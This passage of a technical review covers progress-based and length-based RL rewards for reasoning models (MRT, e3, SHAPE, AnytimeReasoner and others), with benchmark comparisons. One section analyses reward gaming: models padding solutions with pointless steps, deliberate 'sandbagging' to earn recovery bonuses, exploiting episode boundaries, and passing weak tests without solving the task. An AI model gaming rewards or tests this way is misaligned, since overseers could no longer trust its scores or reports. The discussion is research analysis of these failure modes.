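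Joining Wang and colleagues' measured points with straight lines gives a normalized regret of about 0.25 at 16,000 tokens. But the models still answer about 23% of the questions wrongly at that budget, so about 0.23 would remain even if they reached their final accuracy at the first token. Nearly all of the regret therefore comes from questions the models still get wrong at 16,000 tokens, rather than from slow reasoning.

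Qu and colleagues also tried a comparator that a model could match. At each point, they used the better of a single answer from the current cut and a majority vote from an earlier one. Regret is then positive only where stopping early and voting would have done better. This measures wasted reasoning more directly, but it is lenient in a different way, because a model whose votes are as bad as its single answers has no regret.

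### What a forced answer measures

The other weak point is μ, because a forced answer may greatly understate how much the partial trace would help if the model kept reasoning. Halfway through a long calculation, a model might answer correctly 10% of the time if interrupted and 90% of the time if allowed to finish. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave models partial traces written by other models and found that the receiving models often did better when they could continue reasoning than when they had to answer at once. On AIME problems and ZebraLogic logic puzzles, forced answers stayed poor until late in the trace. On such tasks, competent reasoning may produce a flat curve followed by a jump, as in trace C.

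How the answer is obtained also matters. Wang and colleagues gave the last 1,000 tokens of each unfinished trace to Jev, a model that picks one of the listed options without writing any text. Jev chose correctly in 65.0% of these cases, compared with 57.0% for the original models when they were forced to answer from the same tokens. The original models may therefore fail to use some of the information in their partial traces. However, Jev is also much more accurate from the question alone (68.0% against 53.4% over all questions), so its lead may come largely from knowledge it had before seeing the trace.

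Forcing an early answer can also make a partial trace look more useful than it is, because the model may keep reasoning in its answer. Wu and colleagues found that models interrupted early on hard problems often did this, sometimes writing ten times as much in the answer section as they would have after a full trace. Making them give a boxed answer immediately shortened the response on maths problems but lowered accuracy. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports the same behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model related to the one in the R1 study, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only a final answer when told to.

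This matters for the R1 result because Qu and colleagues' prompt asks for a step-by-step explanation of up to 4,096 tokens, half the cap on the trace itself. If the model solved some problems afresh in that explanation, the early cuts would overstate the progress the trace had made by then, and the curve would be flatter than the true one. I can't easily say how much of the stall this explains. The early votes would still be as useful in practice, but some of their accuracy would come from the new reasoning.

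Forced answers have some independent support. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared them with probes, small classifiers that predict the model's final answer from its internal activations. On the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the two methods broadly agreed. Both were accurate almost from the start on easy recall questions, and both improved gradually along the trace on GPQA-Diamond. In smaller R1 models, forced answers did worse relative to the probes. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the interrupting prompt may be the cause, since the model would not have written that text itself. A simple precaution is to vary the prompt's wording, as *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) does with two versions.

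Even accurate forced answers can give credit to the wrong part of a trace. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forced 100 answers after each sentence and measured how far each sentence shifted their distribution. Calculations shifted it most, but the paper cautions that earlier statements may already have determined those calculations. If a model finds the right plan in one episode and carries it out in the next, its best guess may improve only in the second, and the plan will appear to have contributed nothing. This error matters more when the forced answers are also used for training, as in the progress reward that Qu and colleagues derive from regret. A model trained that way could learn to favour steps that improve its guess immediately over slower work that helps later.

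## Rewarding progress: meta reinforcement fine-tuning

Training models for low regret should make their traces more efficient, but Qu and colleagues argue that nobody can do this directly, because the comparator in the definition of regret is unknown. They replace regret with the progress made by each episode, which an algorithm can estimate from the model's own answers. Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a reward for progress to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

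### From regret to progress

Qu and colleagues start from a row of slot machines with fixed payouts. A player can try a risky new machine or keep playing the best one so far. Either way, regret stays low if the player's best guess keeps improving. In a trace, an episode corresponds to a pull, and the best-guess policy μ supplies the guess. The progress of an episode zⱼ that follows the text c is

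progress(zⱼ; c) = J(x; μ(· | x, c, zⱼ)) − J(x; μ(· | x, c))

An episode that raises the chance of a correct forced answer from 0.3 to 0.8 receives a reward of 0.5, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 receives −0.1. An episode that only rules out a bad approach still counts as progress if it makes the next forced answer more reliable.

The idea comes from *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which shares some authors with the MRT paper. *Rewarding Progress* scored each step of a solution by how much it changed a separate "prover" policy's chance of success. It argued against scoring steps mainly on mathematical correctness, because a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to reach the answer. MRT applies the same measure to whole episodes.

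The full objective, which training maximises, is

E[r(x, z)] + α × E[ Σⱼ progress(zⱼ; cⱼ₋₁) ]

The first term is the outcome reward, and the weight α sets how much progress counts relative to it. In the second term, an earlier checkpoint of the model (the "old policy") writes the text cⱼ₋₁ that comes before each episode, and the current model writes only the episode. Qu and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because it keeps each update close to the previous policy, and partly because it works with existing training code without branching off new traces at every episode.

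### The self-training algorithm

One version of MRT builds on STaR, a method in which a model writes solutions, keeps the ones that reach the right answer and learns to imitate them. For each problem, the algorithm does the following:

1. The model writes a trace, and the software splits it into episodes.
2. After each episode, the software ends the reasoning and has the model answer 20 times. The share of correct answers estimates the chance of success at that point.
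3. The algorithm finds the point with the most total progress so far and discards the rest of the trace.
4. If the model answers correctly from there, the shortened trace and the answer join the training set.

The model is then fine-tuned on this set, and the process repeats for several rounds. Total progress up to a point is the chance of success there minus the chance at the start, so step 3 cuts each trace where the model's best guess is most likely to be correct. If the chances are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, step 3 removes the last episode. The model therefore trains on examples that stop before further reasoning makes a good answer worse. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of about 0.1 for 20 answers and a true chance of 0.3.

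### The reinforcement algorithm

The other version builds on GRPO. For each question, the model writes part of a trace and stops after a randomly chosen episode. From that shared prefix, half of the further samples answer at once and half continue reasoning to the end. The immediate answers give an estimate of J(prefix), the chance of success at the cut. In the slides for *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning*, a continuation with outcome r then receives

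r′ = r + α × (r − J(prefix))

Suppose J(prefix) is 0.3 and α is 1. A correct continuation receives a reward of 1.7 and a wrong one receives −0.3. If 80% of continuations are correct, the bonus averages 0.5, which is the progress made after the cut.

What the bonus does depends on how the algorithm normalises these rewards. J(prefix) is the same for every continuation from one prefix, so subtracting the continuations' average reward removes it, and dividing by their standard deviation removes the factor of 1 + α. What remains is the ordinary GRPO advantage, as if there were no bonus. Qu and colleagues avoid this by normalising over both halves together. In the example, the continuations then have an average advantage of about +0.5 and the immediate answers about −0.5. If the update covers the tokens that end the reasoning, it makes stopping at this point less likely. Where continuing lowers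 accuracy, the signs reverse. A good part of what this version teaches may therefore be when to stop. (The pseudocode skips the normalisation and uses r′ directly, in which case J(prefix) mainly reduces noise.)

### What the bonus rewards

The three traces from the discussion of regret show what the objective favours. Each starts with a 0.2 chance of success.

| Trace | Progress in episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total progress | Regret |
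|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Progress telescopes when summed over a trace: every intermediate chance is added once and subtracted once, leaving the final chance minus the initial one. A and B therefore have the same total progress, although A has nearly twice the regret, and C has the most of both. A reward for total progress would mostly repeat the outcome reward. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bonus of this form can speed up learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

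MRT's objective avoids this because the old policy, not the current model, generates the text before the episode being scored. When the objective scores episode 3, episode 1 therefore gets no credit for the later progress. Each episode earns a bonus only for its immediate gain. This favours B's opening over A's, as regret does, and gives C's first two episodes no bonus.

As a result, the objective can favour immediate gains over slow exploration. B's first episode leads to a final chance of success of 0.8 and gains 0.4 immediately, so it is worth 0.8 + 0.4α. C's first episode leads to 0.9 but gains nothing immediately, so it is worth 0.9. If α is above 0.25, the objective favours B's first episode even though C has the higher final chance of success. Like regret, this objective suits a user who may interrupt the model better than one who is waiting for a long proof. In a long proof, only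 the outcome reward supports early work that brings no immediate gain, because the bonus favours steps that help immediately.

The reinforcement algorithm penalizes slow work less than the objective it is meant to implement, because its bonus covers everything after the cut. If the cut falls after C's first episode, episodes 2 and 3 share the credit for the gain of 0.7.

The unknown comparator is also less of an obstacle than Qu and colleagues suggest, because it cancels out when comparing policies trained from the same base model. For a fixed set of stopping points, the policy with the highest sum of chances has the lowest regret, and anyone can estimate that sum. The sums for A, B and C are 1.4, 2.1 and 1.3, each equal to 3 minus that policy's regret.

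*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnytimeReasoner, which trains on such a sum. It forces the model to answer after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and credits each token with the success at every later stopping point. C's early episodes would therefore get some credit for the final jump. Qi and colleagues call MRT greedy because it optimizes only one episode ahead. That is a fair description of MRT's written objective, but less so of its reinforcement algorithm.

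### Results on maths problems

Qu and colleagues tested the reinforcement version on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 4,000 NuminaMath problems. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already undergone RL on 40,000 problems, on 919 AIME problems from 1989 to 2023. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 answers per problem with a budget of about 16,000 tokens.

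| Model and training | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | MinervaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5 | 42.8 | 36.7 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 24.6 |
| + GRPO | 55.0 | 44.5 | 39.3 | 84.9 | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| + length penalty | 50.8 | 40.3 | 30.3 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 23.0 |
| + MRT | 55.9 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 24.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 28.7 | 26.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 | 19.8 |
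| + GRPO | 46.0 | 29.8 | 27.3 | 80.3 | 70.5 | 22.1 |
| + MRT | 47.1 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 80.4 | 72.9 | 22.5 |

The paper's headline claim is a "2-3x" relative gain in performance over outcome-reward RL. That figure is the ratio of the accuracy points each method added. On DeepScaleR, MRT added 1.4 points and GRPO added 0.5, a ratio of 2.8. On the other model, MRT added 2.2 points and GRPO added 1.1, a ratio of 2. In absolute terms, MRT beat GRPO by about one point on each model.

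Qu and colleagues reasonably point out that both models had already learned from RL or from the outputs of an RL-trained model, so any further gain was likely to be small. But a ratio with 0.5 in the denominator is sensitive to small changes in score. If GRPO had scored 0.4 points higher on DeepScaleR, the ratio would have fallen from 2.8 to about 1.6. The largest single difference, 2.7 points on AIME 2024, is less than one problem out of 30. Drawing 20 answers per problem reduces the noise from sampling, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

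Ai and colleagues ran both methods again on three models, with different training problems and a cap of 32,768 tokens. They used the same five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO accuracy (%) | MRT accuracy (%) | GRPO tokens | MRT tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1 | 51.9 | 6,111 | 4,632 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6 | 57.1 | 5,416 | 4,238 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 74.2 | 9,650 | 8,295 |

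MRT used 14% to 24% fewer tokens on every model, but it was more accurate on only one. Ai and colleagues included MRT as a baseline for their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did. Still, the token saving looks more dependable than the accuracy gain. *Learning to Think* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) also lists results for MRT and GRPO, but these match the original numbers to the decimal, so they add no independent evidence.

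Qu and colleagues' own estimates of the saving are larger. They plotted accuracy under majority voting against total tokens spent. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained with MRT matched the accuracy of the original model with about a fifth of the tokens on AIME 2024 and about a quarter on MATH-500. MRT was only 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as GRPO, so ordinary RL would also have achieved most of the fivefold saving.

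### Training Llama to backtrack

In a second set of experiments, Qu and colleagues used the fixed format in which the model backtracks from a faulty step after each full solution. In one example, the model must find the conjugate of (1 + i)(3i) + 2. It drops a term and answers −1, then goes back to step 3, redoes the multiplication and gets −1 − 3i.

The base models, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, couldn't produce useful backtracks at first, and RL can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs, so the researchers began with supervised examples. They searched a tree of partial solutions for each problem and built traces containing a mistake, a return to a step with a high estimated chance of success, and a correct solution from there. These traces were easier for the model to learn than ones that joined an arbitrary wrong solution to a right one, as RISE, an earlier self-correction method, had done.

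They then trained with MRT and tested on AIME problems from 1989 to 2023. Training covered only one backtrack per trace, but the fixed format let the model continue for many more rounds, using a sliding window that kept only the last 2,048 tokens in view. This way, the 8-billion-parameter model became over 30% more token-efficient, and a 3-billion-parameter model needed 1.6 times fewer tokens than one trained with GRPO. The backtracking episodes also made more progress on average than those of models trained on outcomes alone. The sliding window requires each round to end in a complete solution, so these results don't carry over directly to free-form traces.

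### Beyond the training budget

A model that has learned to keep making progress should benefit from more tokens than it had in training. To test this, Qu and colleagues added "Wait" or a similar phrase whenever the model was about to stop, up to eight times, allowing at most 2,048 more tokens each time. This extended the budget from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens. On AIME 2025, the MRT models had the lowest normalised regret at every budget.

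However, normalised regret is a running average, so a model that is ahead at 16,384 tokens can stay ahead at 32,768 without improving. The accuracy curves show extrapolation more directly. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the STaR version of MRT extrapolated better than the models it was compared with through six extensions, but its accuracy dipped at eight. For DeepScaleR, which used the reinforcement version, MRT started with higher accuracy, but all the methods extrapolated about equally well. Most of the evidence that progress rewards improve extrapolation therefore comes from one model.

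### The cost of the extra answers

MRT samples extra answers during training to estimate progress. Qu and colleagues didn't run the reinforcement version on their 7-billion-parameter model because it required too much compute, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare MRT with GRPO at equal total compute. With the same compute, GRPO could have trained on more traces or for more steps, which might have closed part of a one-point gap.

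Later work suggests that the overhead can be small. Ai and colleagues limited each forced answer to 16 tokens and reused the computation for the shared prefix. Estimating the chance of success at eight points instead of one added 17% overhead to training. Qi and colleagues put the overhead of AnytimeReasoner at under 10% compared with GRPO. Very short answers also prevent the model from solving the problem afresh after being interrupted, but they may lead to underestimating the value of a partial trace.

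### Length penalties

A simpler way to save tokens is to reduce the reward for every token written. In Qu and colleagues' test, this lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy from 54.5% to 50.8%. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) tested two length-based rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with GRPO, one shortened responses by 37.8% and reduced accuracy by 14.2%, while the other shortened responses by 43.2% and reduced accuracy by 8.7%.

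Many newer methods adjust the length penalty to the problem's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by sᵞ, where s is the share of sampled answers that were right and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, a problem the model solves a quarter of the time carries a quarter of the full penalty. *PACE* (2026) also scales its penalty by the success rate, and it protects the opening of the trace from compression. *CODA* (2026) argues that one such method mainly shortens responses and doesn't move the saved tokens to harder problems.

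These methods assume that hard problems benefit most from longer reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Qwen3 models by comparing answers of different lengths to the same question. Length made little difference on questions that a model almost always got right or got right at most a quarter of the time. It mattered on the questions in between, where accuracy peaked at around the average length of a correct answer. So extra tokens may help least on the hardest problems, where these methods are most lenient about length.

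He and colleagues also trained models with simple rewards for short or long answers. With the reward for brevity, Qwen3-4B's answers got shorter at first and then longer, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. They suspect that rewarding brevity had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. The reward for length produced longer answers, but the extra text became increasingly repetitive later in training.

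Their alternative, CARE, sorts the sampled answers to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. If three of the four shorter answers are right but only one of the four longer ones is, CARE rewards brevity on that question. In the opposite case, it rewards length. CARE scored up to 4 points higher than GRPO on HMMT 2026, a mathematics competition, and cut Qwen3-4B's average answer length by 37% compared with the base model. But with groups this small, one or two lucky answers can decide whether CARE rewards brevity or length.

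### Later rewards for progress

Most later methods keep the forced answers but change how training uses them. In L2T, by Wang, Qiang and colleagues, the reward is the gain in the chance of success minus an estimate of how much redundant information the episode would store in the weights. They report averages of 57.8% with DeepScaleR and 49.2% with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, against 55.9% and 47.1% for MRT.

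Qi and colleagues report 32.7% on AIME 2024 for AnytimeReasoner and 30.3% for MRT, but they trained on about 40,000 problems, ten times as many as MRT used for that model. Their controlled comparisons are more informative. They replaced GRPO's final reward with rewards at several budgets and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose on average across budgets and at the largest one, and traces got shorter without a length penalty. Using length penalties instead also shortened traces, but accuracy fell and training became unstable.

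Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, address a case that the chance of success alone misses. A model may be unlikely to answer correctly because it is still exploring, or because it has settled on a wrong answer. They combine the probability the model gives to the right answer (Acc) with its confidence in whatever answer it gives (Conf), both between 0 and 1:

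potential = 1.5 × Acc × Conf + 0.5 × Acc − Conf

The potential is 1 when the model is sure and right, −1 when it is sure and wrong, and near 0 when it is undecided. SPAE rewards rises in this potential and penalises falls. Once the potential has passed 0.9, SPAE also reduces the credit for further text, to discourage needless checking. A trace like C therefore fares better than it would if every flat stretch were treated alike, as long as the model stays undecided while it works. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SPAE averaged 63.9% accuracy with 6,825 tokens, compared with 62.7% and 8,213 tokens for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. On a Llama model of similar size, accuracy was almost equal (60.2% and 60.1%), so the main gain was again in length.

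Ai and colleagues' method, SHAPE, penalizes long episodes. It rewards γ × (chance of success after) − (chance of success before), where γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the episode gets longer. A long episode that starts at 0.8 has to reach about 0.89 to avoid a negative reward, while one that starts at 0.1 needs only 0.11. The penalty for exploring is therefore small when the model's chance of success is low and larger once it probably has the answer. SHAPE beat GRPO by 2.6, 3.8 and 3.1 points on the three models in the rerun, with 23% to 32% fewer tokens. Letting γ fall as low as 0.7 made performance collapse, because the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

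*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) rewards document-search agents for finding evidence that reduces their uncertainty, even if their final answer is wrong. In one case, an agent found the right evidence about a film character but made a mistake in its final reasoning. An outcome reward would have given the whole attempt zero, while the information reward gave that search 0.81. Qu and colleagues wanted this kind of credit for making progress. However, an agent can also earn it for evidence it never uses.

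The main results for MRT, L2T, AnytimeReasoner, SPAE and SHAPE all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. It is unclear whether a progress reward still helps a frontier model, which already gets far more from its traces.

### Whether a model can game the progress reward

Rewards for intermediate steps have a poor record. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained against a neural network that scored each step learned to write nonsense or unnecessary steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites other studies in which models added correct but pointless steps to their solutions without getting more answers right. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes more generally that every term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

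MRT avoids the most obvious weakness because it checks forced answers against the answer key instead of using a trained network to judge whether a step looks good. Telescoping gives some further protection. Suppose a trace's chance of success runs 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6. Summed progress is 0.4, the same as it would be without the setback. A reward that counted only the gains would be 0.7, and a model could increase it by repeatedly losing and regaining ground. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this in another way, by crediting a step only when it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above every earlier level.

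Ai and colleagues argue that MRT still encourages "sandbagging", in which a model gets itself into a bad position to collect a large bonus for recovering. They write the bonus for each segment as the final outcome minus the chance of success at that segment. If traces A, B and C all end correctly and the chance of success is measured at the start of each episode, their bonuses add up to 2.2, 1.5 and 2.4. Training on that sum would reward the slowest traces most, which is the opposite of MRT's purpose.

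But Qu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't add up bonuses in this way. It draws one cut per question and rewards only the text after it, so the text that caused a setback is not rewarded for the recovery. As evidence of sandbagging, Ai and colleagues show that the share of steps that lowered the chance of success was erratic under MRT and spiked late in training, while under SHAPE it declined steadily. This shows that MRT failed to prevent setbacks, but failed exploration or unstable training could produce the same spikes. Elsewhere in the paper, Ai and colleagues also describe MRT's reward as "not hackable".

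Other ways to exploit the reward seem more plausible. Qi and colleagues warn that a model might exploit the loose definition of an episode, since its choice of words can determine where one ends. The model being trained also produces the forced answers, so the measured gap between stopping and continuing could widen because the immediate answers got worse. AnytimeReasoner is less prone to this because it separately trains the model to answer well from unfinished reasoning.

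None of these designs protects against a faulty answer key or a weak set of tests, because progress is a change in the chance that the checker will accept the answer. If a program can pass the tests without solving the task, the episode in which the model discovers such a program will show a large gain, and MRT will reward that episode directly.

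## How plain outcome rewards lengthen the search

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without rewarding progress or length, yet its traces grew longer and came to include more checking. In *e3* ("exploration enables extrapolation"), Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the one behind MRT, argue that the growth comes mainly from the penalty on failed traces, provided the model is better at checking answers than at producing them.

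### Better guesses or more guesses

Suppose a model makes one attempt after another inside a trace. Each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others. The model recognises a correct answer whenever it writes one and stops there, and otherwise it gives up after k attempts. Its chance of success is

1 − pᵏ

With p = 0.8, that is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

Training can raise this figure by lowering p, so that the model guesses better, or by raising k, so that it searches more. To reach 67% with a single attempt, p would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.33, and the model may lack the knowledge for that. Five attempts reach 67% with p still at 0.8, and they only require the model to continue after a failure.

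A larger k only helps if the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise it stays at 20% however long it goes on. (In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, length and accuracy grew much less on a task where the model was poor at checking.)

Treating attempts as independent is also a simplification, because the model can read its earlier failures. If ten candidates are equally likely and one is right, ten independent guesses find it 65% of the time, while ten guesses without repeats always find it. Setlur and colleagues tested for dependence between attempts in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. As training went on, each new attempt depended more on the earlier ones, and the model became much less likely to repeat the attempt it had just made.

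### How a penalty keeps the model going

GRPO gives a failed trace a negative advantage, which makes every token in it less likely, including the stop token that ends it. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so the other tokens gain whatever probability the stop token loses.

Suppose that after a wrong answer a model stops with probability 0.90, writes "Wait" with probability 0.08 and writes a third token with probability 0.02. The network computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, the update lowers the stop token's logit by 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 and raises the other two logits by their tokens' probabilities, 0.08 and 0.02. The new probabilities are 0.884, 0.094 and 0.022, which is a small change, but training makes thousands of updates.

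Now suppose the model writes "Wait", tries again and succeeds. The whole trace gets a positive advantage, which makes "Wait" more likely after the wrong answer and stopping more likely after the right one. If the second attempt fails, the penalty makes stopping less likely after that failure too. So k rises even though the reward has no term for the number of attempts.

The example also shows that the starting model matters, because the penalty doesn't indicate what the model should have written instead. Most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already next most likely. The model searches more if that is a fresh attempt, but only becomes repetitive if it is a repeat of the last paragraph. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that long training dominated by negative updates can also make a model's choice of tokens more and more random,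 and its experiments used the last checkpoint saved before that happened.

Training only on successes lacks this pressure to search longer. Supervised fine-tuning and STaR raise the probability of the tokens in correct traces, including the stop token at the end, and discard the incorrect ones. If a model usually stops after one attempt, most of its correct traces contain only one attempt. Training on them mostly improves the first guess, and the model still tends to stop early.

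### Removing the penalty

To test this, Setlur and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version called GRPOMask, which sets the updates from failed traces to zero. On Countdown, the number of attempts and the length of the traces levelled off under GRPOMask, and accuracy suffered. On competition maths, the number of checks per trace fell. The masked model's token choices also grew less varied, and it more often got stuck repeating text when it had to write past its training budget. On maths problems that a strong 32-billion-parameter model had failed 32 times in a row, doubling the token budget at test time widened GRPO's lead.

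The paper also tests a toy version without language. A policy chooses among 100 ordinary actions and a stop action, seeing only its previous choice. It earns 1 as soon as it picks the one right action, and nothing if it stops first or reaches the 100-step limit. At the start, stopping is the most likely action and the right action is the least likely. Under GRPO, the average length rose from 15 to 45 steps as the chance of stopping fell. With that many tries per run, the policy began to find the right action. It then learned to choose that action directly, so the reward rose sharply and the length fell again. Under GRPOMask, neither length nor reward improved, because the policy had nothing to learn from until it found the right action.

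The penalty also helped by giving rare actions a better chance. Setlur and colleagues prove that if the most likely action at some point is wrong, penalising it after the policy samples it spreads the probabilities more evenly. Without the penalty, the probabilities change only when the policy samples the right action.

Length drops at the end of the toy run because there is only one task, so the right action is always the same and the policy can memorise it. Thousands of different maths problems have no single right action to memorise, and Setlur and colleagues didn't see the drop in their language models. The toy therefore illustrates how k grows, but not how a model learns a search that works on new problems.

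Success-only training can lengthen answers too, under conditions that Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, work out exactly. Their task is to multiply a row of +1s and −1s. The training text contains some long answers, which work through the row step by step, and many short ones, which give only the result. A model trained on this text learns to write correct long answers, but its short answers are coin flips. If a share q of its answers are long and STaR keeps only the correct ones, the share of long answers in the next round is

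q ÷ (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q/(1 + q)

The share of long answers rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and then 47% over three rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, long answers become the default after a few such rounds.

This qualifies the argument in *e3*, because selection alone is enough to lengthen answers when the model already writes long ones occasionally and they succeed more often. But in this experiment the answers stopped growing at 50 tokens, the length of the longest examples in the training text. The penalty matters more when successful long traces are too rare for selection to work.

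### Longer traces without more search

Outcome rewards don't always lengthen traces. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters got shorter during training, possibly because shorter responses were more likely to finish within the token budget. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove the length almost to zero as the model learned to answer questions about audio without reasoning first.

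When traces do grow, the extra text may not be useful. In one training run in *Residual Advantage* (2026), failed responses grew to between 9,000 and 12,000 tokens, while correct ones stayed below about 4,000. The run isn't a clean test of outcome rewards, because a teacher model guided it and the reward penalised length only in correct responses. Still, one would expect this pattern if penalties make a model reluctant to stop on problems it can't solve.

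*Ring-Zero* (2026) worked at a much larger scale, training a trillion-parameter base model without worked examples and doubling the response limit every 800 steps from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Response length and reward rose together, and after this first stage the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026. On a smaller model, however, a 32,000-token limit produced much longer responses than a 16,000-token limit for only slightly more reward.

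They also found that growth depends on how the algorithm averages its updates. Their first stage gave every token equal weight, so long traces counted for more. They later gave every trace equal weight, which they say prevented uncontrolled growth. Setlur and colleagues also gave every token equal weight, so some of the growth in their runs may come from the averaging. But if GRPO and GRPOMask averaged in the same way, the averaging wouldn't explain why GRPO's traces grew more.

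### The training budget

A trace that hits the token budget before it reaches an answer counts as a failure. It contains no stop token to penalise, so the update penalises the tokens the model did write, including every "Wait" that led to another attempt. If the budget is too small, penalising failures will therefore shorten traces instead of lengthening them.

Suppose each attempt takes 1,500 tokens and fails with probability 0.8. A budget of 4,000 tokens allows two attempts, which gives a 36% chance of success. A budget of 8,000 tokens allows five attempts (67%), and 16,000 allows ten (89%). At 4,000 tokens, the model gains more from improving its first guess than from learning to persist.

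Setlur and colleagues trained models on easy maths problems with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained at 4,000 did best when tested at 4,000, but it gained nothing when its test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. A single score for 16,000 tokens is a noisy training signal, and the model trained at that budget did worse when tested at 16,000 than the model trained at 8,000. Training at 8,000 gave the best results at longer test budgets.

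The difficulty of the training problems also matters. With a training budget of 8,000 tokens, a model trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard problems scored 58.9% on a similar mix at the same budget, compared with 54.3% for a model trained only on easy problems. But on AIME 2025 with 32,000 tokens, the model trained only on easy problems did best, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the training budget: solutions to hard problems rarely fit into 8,000 tokens, so training on them at that budget penalizes long attempts.

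Easy training problems with a generous token budget cause a different failure. After training on Countdown with three numbers and a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the model made many short attempts. On problems that needed five equations, it still tried combinations of at most three.

Setlur and colleagues therefore raise the difficulty and the budget together. For each new set of problems, they choose the smallest budget B, above a sensible minimum, for which

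accuracy at 2B ≤ 1.2 × accuracy at B

If a model scores 30% at 4,000 tokens, 40% at 8,000 and 44% at 16,000, the rule gives a budget of 8,000. Doubling the budget from 4,000 multiplies accuracy by 1.33, so a 4,000-token budget would cut off too many useful traces. Doubling it again multiplies accuracy by only 1.1. In the final recipe, the model trains on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones at 16,000.

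### Results for a small model

They applied the recipe to Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one try and the percentage solved at least once in 32 tries.

| Model | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 32 tries | HMMT 2025, one try | HMMT 2025, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5 | 65.2 | 22.2 | 54.9 |
| Nemotron-Reasoning-1.5B | 33.6 | 58.0 | 17.4 | 45.0 |
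| e3-1.7B | 43.8 | 67.2 | 24.7 | 56.1 |

On AIME 2025, the gain of 8.3 points is about two and a half problems out of 30. The gain on HMMT is much smaller. With 32 tries, the gains shrink to 2.0 and 1.2 points, so the model mostly became more reliable on problems that the original could already solve occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether RL discovers new solutions or only "sharpens" a model towards answers it already gives, and the results with 32 tries allow for only a little discovery. Setlur and Kumar try to settle the dispute by arguing that RL with short budgets and narrow data leads to sharpening, while chaining skills over longer traces can lead to discovery.

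The evidence on extrapolation to longer traces is better. The model never trained on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, yet its accuracy kept rising up to 32,000 without any added "Wait" prompts. Extending its traces with such prompts worked less well. On Countdown, models trained with a budget of 500 to 1,000 tokens were still improving at 8 to 16 times that length.

Most other open models that Setlur and colleagues tested on AIME 2025 stopped improving at about 16,000 tokens. Their theory doesn't easily explain why the models trained with RL, and so with penalties for failure, extrapolated no better than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had only imitated R1's traces. They suspect that R1's traces vary enough in length to teach the same habit. Penalties alone don't guarantee extrapolation, and the curriculum may explain much of the result with Qwen3-1.7B. Even that model began to repeat itself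 beyond a certain length, which kept the researchers from training it on longer traces.

### Paying for length directly

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, doubt that outcome rewards can lengthen the search far enough. They argue that a long search needs a long trace, but that a model rarely produces one. If the chance of stopping is at least ε at every token, the probability of a trace of exactly L tokens is below

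(1 − ε)^(L − 1)

which shrinks exponentially with L. They call this the "Shallow Exploration Trap".

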